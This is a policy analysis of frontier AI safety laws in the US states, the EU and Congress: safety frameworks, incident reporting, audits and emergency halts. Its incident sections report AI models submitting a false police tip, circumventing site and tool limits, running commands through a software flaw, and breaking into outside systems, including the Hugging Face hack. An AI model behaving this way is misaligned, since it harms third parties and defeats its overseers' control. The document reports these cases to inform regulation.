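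For AI, protecting a model's weights from theft is an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because computer security already has established good practice. Loss of control is harder to treat this way, because HSE notes that good practice may not exist for new hazards, and no developer has decades of experience in controlling systems more capable than its staff. A law that required "good practice" here might only require what the leading companies were already doing.

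The more a measure costs, the more its supporters need some idea of the probability of catastrophe, though a break-even figure is often enough. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the chance without it is at least 0.2% a year. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 0.01% would reject it, and someone who thinks it is 2% would support it. If a measure with the same effect cost only $10 million a year, the break-even chance would be 0.002%, and both should support it.

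## Duties on developers: safety frameworks, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, follow the practices they describe, and report safety incidents to the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three state laws. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on more companies. None of the frontier AI laws sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be.

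### Who is bound

The state laws use two thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must have a safety framework. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at universities. Gluck notes that California's law has neither limit.

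The EU has a lower tier as well. According to CSIS, providers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The duties on systemic risk start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or when the EU designates a smaller model. Four hypothetical developers show the difference:

| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, revenue of $2 billion | All duties | Systemic-risk duties |
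| Model of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, revenue of $100 million | Release and incident reports, but no framework | Systemic-risk duties |
| Model of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, revenue of $2 billion | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Model of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, revenue of $100 million | None | Documentation and copyright only, unless the EU designates the model |

Compute is a practical way to choose which developers to examine, although it does not measure danger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. If the threshold were based on dangerous capabilities instead, someone would have to test every model to find out which ones the law required developers to test. Training at this scale is also expensive, so most universities and start-ups fall below the threshold.

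The threshold is harder for outsiders to check than for developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stated that no existing model reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations. CSIS counted three that did in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. About 15 more were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic is not on CSIS's list of covered developers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025. The timing, just before California's law took effect, suggests that Anthropic expected the law to apply to it.

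A bigger problem is that smaller models keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> three years later, which is below the state threshold but above the EU's. After five years it would be below both. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on its distilled model R1, though the research leading up to it cost much more. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

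Legislators have tried several remedies. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but naming distillation would not have helped if developers switched to another technique. A Michigan bill would cover any model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent $100 million on models in the past year. The EU's power to designate models is more flexible than either approach, and CSIS recommends that American legislators consider something like it. Legislators who copy this power should also list the grounds for designation, so that small developers can predict whether the law will apply to them.

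### The duties, from planning to audit

#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company:

- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reduces that risk and reviews the results before release;
- uses outside experts to assess risks and safeguards;
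- protects the weights of unreleased models;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages risks from using its models internally.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

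These laws list the topics a safety framework must cover and leave the content to the developer. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any specific test, so a company could meet its own commitments by promising very little. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also write their own frameworks, but the Code sets more detailed criteria for them. Signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can demand more from developers than American regulators can. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, so the public can see more in the US than in the EU.

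#### Risks from internal use

Developers use new models for coding and research before they release them, and a model can escape control or help an employee do harm during that time. The state laws therefore cover internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state (in California, the Office of Emergency Services) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

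A developer must send a summary only if it has made an assessment. One that examines its internal use thoroughly will have more to send than one that barely looks, so a short summary is not evidence of low risk.

#### Release reports and model weights

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a model card, which companies often publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable.

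This duty makes a common practice mandatory. In July 2025, before any of these laws applied, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. A large developer that did the same in California could now face a fine.

The state laws' rules on model weights are weaker. A framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, but the laws set no security standard. If someone steals the weights, the developer does not have to report a critical safety incident until the theft causes a death or injury, which may be months later. The EU makes cybersecurity a direct obligation, and its Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

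#### Critical safety incidents

| Rules | Normal deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | 72 hours | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | When the provider learns that its model was involved |

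All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In those cases, the report goes to an authority that can act on it, such as the police.

The states require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company can usually supply that in 72 hours, even though the deadline leaves little time to investigate, and explain the causes later. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois also prevents a developer from delaying its report by prolonging its investigation.

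#### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster, they must also report to their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the complaint implicates. New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill.

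The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds hidden test results may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Extending protection to every employee and contractor would add very little work for developers, since it would require no new tests or documents. In the EU, a separate directive on whistleblowing covers reports of violations of the AI Act.

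#### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

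The audit examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. If a framework allows a company to release a model that gives some help with a pathogen, the auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure before the release. The auditor must also assess internal controls, such as whether the people responsible for safety have real authority, which may reveal more about the company than comparing documents would.

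Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence.

The EU Code requires outside evaluation of the model itself. Signatories can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators. CSIS reports that companies thought the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who led the Code's work on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

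### Dates and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
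| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose its approach | As in California | Yearly compliance audit | Model evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year | Providers notify the Commission of models above the threshold |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million state fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. New York's legislature originally passed fines ten times higher than those in the final law. The state fines would give such a company little financial reason to delay releasing a valuable model, although they can add up over several violations and a public lawsuit could harm the company's reputation.

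California's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish release reports and report incidents, but the Act provides no civil penalty for failing to do so.

New York and Illinois require large developers to register by filing a statement of their ownership and contacts, and to help pay for the agency that administers the law. Developers that operate without a current statement can owe a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

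A provider that doesn't sign the Code must find another way of showing that it complies with the AI Act.

### How good the frameworks are

The state laws rely on documents that companies write themselves, so the quality of those documents matters. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines the largest risk it will accept.

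A researcher scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

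| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as oversight and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy one another's practices without solving any scientific problem. For example, Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its framework, and the Emirati company G42 commits to yearly external audits. But eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

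Other weaknesses appeared in nearly every framework:

- Companies described almost no process for discovering kinds of risk they had not already listed.
- No company stated both how severe a harm it would tolerate and how likely that harm could be.
- No company set a precise, measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
- Plans for preventing loss of control were mostly descriptions of future research, with a median score of 6%.
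- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its standards if competitors do. Anthropic said in the May 2025 version of its framework that it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If every company reasoned this way, they could all end up lowering their standards to match the least careful one.

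Stelling and colleagues chose demanding criteria, so a score of 18% does not mean that companies do 18% of what safety requires. They graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. They note that Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on their scale but well below it in another organisation's ratings, which considered other evidence. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they graded, and the scores cannot show whether California's law has since improved the frameworks.

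The evaluation is still a useful warning about enforcement. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. xAI's framework says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, so xAI would not break that commitment by leaving the system running. xAI also dropped a draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

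### The false police tip

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how the reporting duties apply to real events. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it might have information on a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted.

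Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, quoting the company's account, that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching a description, although the page contained none. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

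Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company notified the agencies, briefed the White House and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

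#### Whether the laws required a report

California's law was in force, but it probably didn't require Anthropic to report the tip. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the law encourages but does not require a report.

Even if the model was large enough, the tip fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident. It injured nobody and involved no stolen weights, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer.

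The link-shortening cases come closer, because the models were avoiding limits that Anthropic had set. A regulator could argue that disguising a web address is a deceptive technique. The exception for tests might not apply, since it covers only tests designed to provoke such deception. But the regulator would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult if a model had used a shortened link to read an ordinary web page.

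| Rules | In force in October 2026? | Report required for the tip? | Deadline if the tip had led to an injury and the rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Probably not | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | No | Probably not, even if in force | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Illinois | No | Probably not, even if in force | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| EU Code | Yes, for signatories | Probably not | 15 days for serious harm to health |

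The last column covers hypotheticals, such as police acting on the tip and injuring an innocent suspect. In that case, the states would have to decide whether a developer has lost control of a model that submits a form nobody told it not to submit, and none of the three laws defines loss of control.

The case in which Claude ran commands on a server is more likely to fall under the EU Code, which has a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But if the flaw was basic and the effects minimal, Anthropic could argue that the breach was not serious.

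Whether a report would have been late depends on when Anthropic discovered each case. The deadline in California's law starts when the developer discovers an incident, so the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police would not in themselves be a violation. A developer that rarely checks its models' activity can therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happen.

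#### More serious incidents without a reporting duty

Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe than four earlier ones, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the earlier cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

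Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A law that sets a deadline for reporting incidents but doesn't require monitoring gives companies no reason to search this thoroughly and may discourage them from doing so.

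In a similar case, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, while Brookings says it had not opposed the law but had emphasised the need for a single federal standard.

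The law could close this gap by adding a fifth kind of critical safety incident for cases where a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would still not cover the false tip, since anyone may use a public form. The law could also require the developer to notify the affected system's owner. Under current state reporting rules, developers send routine incident reports to state officials, who need not pass them on to the victim.

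#### What is known about enforcement

Little is publicly known yet about how California enforces its law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing yearly, anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027. Those summaries may contain very few cases, because events like the Hugging Face hack don't qualify. A low number would therefore be weak evidence of how often models behave dangerously.

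Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so an early decision in California on what counts as loss of control could influence how those states interpret their own laws.

### Objections and replies

#### Companies set their own standards

A law that fines companies for breaking their safety commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The state laws partly address this by requiring companies to publish a justification for every material change. This helps outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

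A legislature could go further by requiring measures that at least one company has already adopted, such as a named senior officer with authority over releases, a fixed testing schedule, and a rule for what happens if safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic has such an officer and schedules tests by both time and compute. These requirements would be hard to dismiss as impractical, though a regulator would have to update them as better methods appeared.

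#### The cost is too high

The thresholds address much of this objection, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to write a framework and can use its existing model cards as release reports. Latham & Watkins expects that developers already complying with the California and New York laws will need only modest changes to meet most of Illinois's rules. Brookings reports that some investors still worry that customers and investors might come to expect the same documents from start-ups, which the laws do not cover.

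Audits are the most expensive duty and the one that legislators have most often removed. According to CSIS, drafts of both the California and New York laws included audits until industry opposed them. CSIS also warns that Illinois's duties on auditors could discourage independent researchers from auditing. A state could reduce that risk by penalizing only auditors who knowingly make false statements.

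#### Paperwork may not make anyone safer

None of the three state laws requires a developer to hold back a model because its risks are too high, so a company can publish a careful framework and still release a dangerous model. Brookings asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate. CSIS supports legal duties but concedes they are not enough, because skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards.

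The best defense of these duties is that regulators currently know too little to write detailed safety rules, and the duties give them information they would otherwise lack. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but only if the regulator learns of the right events. By this standard, incident reporting is the weakest part of the state laws, because the most informative failures of 2026 injured nobody and so probably did not have to be reported. The public knows about Anthropic's incidents largely because Anthropic chose to search for them and publish the results.

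## Government power to test, delay or block a model

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois make developers explain their risks but let the company decide whether to release a model. A government can influence that decision by asking to test the model, demanding access to it, imposing a duty of care, ordering a halt in an emergency, or forbidding release without a licence. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these powers for frontier AI. The federal government relied on voluntary commitments and informal pressure, while members of Congress promoted three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

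### What each power demands of the state

In voluntary testing, a developer lets the government examine a model before release. The government needs skilled testers, including some cleared to work with classified information about weapons. It doesn't need a legal definition of danger, because the results have no legal consequences. If testers find that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, they can tell the developer and warn other agencies. The developer may fix the problem, ignore it, or decline to submit its next model.

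Mandatory access means that developers cannot refuse to let the government test a model. To test it before release, the government has to know it exists, so developers must give notice when they start or finish a large training run. The law also has to specify whether developers must provide access before public release or before internal use, since a company may use a model itself for months. A waiting period helps even if officials cannot block a release. If testers learn that a model can find flaws in hospital software, a 30-day wait gives suppliers time to repair them.

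Reviewing every new model would be manageable but continuous work for a government agency. If five developers each release six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days, the 30 reviews take 900 team-days, or about two and a half teams working every day of the year. Also reviewing one substantial update per model would double that to about five teams.

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions, and a regulator or court decides whether it did. Officials needn't test the model before release, but they must be able to obtain the company's records and establish what a careful developer would have done. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If a $20 million test would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, it would save $50 million on average, and skipping it would look careless. This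 reasoning requires someone to defend the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which is difficult.

An emergency halt lets officials suspend a model during its development or use. Officials need to hear of the danger within days, through incident reports, inspectors or whistleblowers, and they need to decide before the evidence is complete. They also need to know who relies on the model, because switching off a system that runs hospital schedules could injure patients. A halt works only while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that an order to the company will not reach. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use a related power under the EU AI Act to tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

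Under a licensing system, a model cannot be sold or released until officials approve it. The state therefore needs a test of which models are acceptable and enough staff to apply it to every release. China has a similar system for public chatbots, whose providers must pass a security assessment and register before launch, although the checks focus on prohibited content. In the United States, OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes, but the idea then lost political support for nearly three years.

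### How US policy changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and voluntarily restricted its release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the model's cyber capabilities as unprecedented. No American frontier AI law would have stopped the company from offering Mythos to everyone or given the federal government a right to test it first.

According to Bullock, the announcement produced a remarkable shift in the Trump administration. Its officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and their main response to the subject had been to try to override state safety laws. At first, CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, still relied on voluntary agreements with developers. It had signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and it signed more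 in 2026.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation was voluntary, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A review that begins just before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face hack in July, because it happened while OpenAI was still evaluating a prototype involved in it. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent using two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, broke into several outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards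 during the test. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another technology company, Modal.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a wide range of other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. They also wanted models examined before internal as well as external deployment. The signatories described companies' recent promises of transparency as progress that would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

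#### The White House accord

The White House responded with another voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which contains commitments by AI companies but has no legal force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Further deadlines under the accord, in December and January, concern standards for keeping AI systems under control and reviews by company boards.

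The accord's date for auditors is a year ahead of Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in January 2028 and will take longer to produce a first report. But Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire an auditor. Under the accord, the government can only complain, withdraw its favour or look for another law to use. For instance, a company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a claim that it had deceived its customers. The control standards matter as much as the auditors, because without a standard an auditor can report what a company does but not whether it is enough.

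In practice, the administration has more influence than the text of these arrangements suggests. Hashim and colleagues say a licensing bill would in effect formalise its current approach, in which developers wait for official approval. Informal approval appeals to officials because they can change their demands as models change. But a company that disagrees has no published test to meet and no clear route of appeal, and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

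### Early proposals in Congress

Mandatory testing had supporters in Congress before Mythos. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed a federal testing programme. Its stated purpose was to give Congress the data and lessons needed to regulate AI later. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act to set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Opponents blocked another bill, which would have given the government 45 days of access.

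In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and that would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Officials could block a model they recognised as dangerous, while the duty of care would give the company a reason to look for dangers that officials had missed. Overriding state laws had already divided opinion on the June House draft, which Bullock judged the best federal safety framework proposed until then but harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption.

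Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 23 September to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Officials enforcing the ban would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, so in practice the ban would depend on the same tests as a licence.

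Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October instead of a bill. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a basis for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. The principles do not bind developers, but they may shape the bills that come before the committee once Democrats control the Senate in January.

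### The July FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, has the most detailed published rules for stopping a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text is still useful to anyone drafting such a power because it shows the choices involved in halting a model.

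Under this version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out, has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
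2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

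Congress would receive every order. These limits would protect companies from a Secretary who wants to punish a political opponent, and would make it harder to keep a model off the market through inaction. The burden would fall on the agency, which would have 45 days to get from a suspicion to a finding it can defend at a hearing.

A developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation lasting 45 days. The largest developers might be able to afford this, since a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously than the fine.

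#### What counts as an imminent catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in property damage and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The Secretary would therefore have no grounds to order a halt over a gradual handover of decisions to AI, or over a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides.

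The July bill's definition covers cyber weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so it could include an attack like NotPetya that people planned and directed with a model's help. California's definition leaves such attacks out. However, the bill replaces California's "expert-level" help with assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that this excludes help anyone can already get from a rival's chatbot. The bill's separate exclusion for public information blocks that argument by ruling out other foundation models as sources, but the weapons clause lacks that wording and should repeat it.

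The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away, so a Secretary could halt any model that might someday help someone make a pathogen. A court would probably give more weight to the word "imminent" and require the harm to be close, but companies and regulators should know which reading applies before an emergency. A clearer test would be whether serious harm could occur before the ordinary procedures had time to prevent it.

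The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from several agencies acting at once. But if the Secretary refused to act or lost in court, the rest of the federal government could not restrict the model for that reason.

#### Who checks the largest developers

Private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would do the regular checking under licences from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each could access a developer's unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

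It would ordinarily judge whether the developer had reduced risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level where the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test and still be very dangerous. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, or $10 billion at $10 million per life, so the model passes. It would fail under a fixed limit such as Britain's, which treats a 50-death accident as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year, whatever the benefits. Everyone would also bear the risk, though most of the benefits would go to the company and its customers.

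Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need to retain such an organisation. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer must meet both thresholds to belong to a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion training a powerful system but sold nothing could therefore be subject to an emergency order, but not to the framework, audit or verification requirements, even though outsiders might know less about its intentions than about any other developer's.

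The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That would help if compute becomes cheap and harmless models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But if smaller models acquire the abilities of today's largest, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover them.

The July bill improves on the state laws' reporting duties. It counts any loss of control, and any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified.

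### The three bills on offer in December

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined their SAFE AI Act on the same day and released a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues find that all three proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

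| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Release requires approval | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
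| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | CAISI can set them |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The last row shows the largest political change since the summer. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Senate's September draft would have overridden state AI laws too. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that states can adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants to leave her state room for its own rules. The change loses votes, though. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three.

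#### Private or government testers

In September, Schiff argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies, calling it one of the most promising suggestions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that voluntary adoption by a few companies would not be enough. The MONITOR Act assigns testing to independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would embed government staff.

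Supporters of private testers argue that the field needs money and talent quickly. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. Licences would give them guaranteed access and paying customers, and competition might improve their methods.

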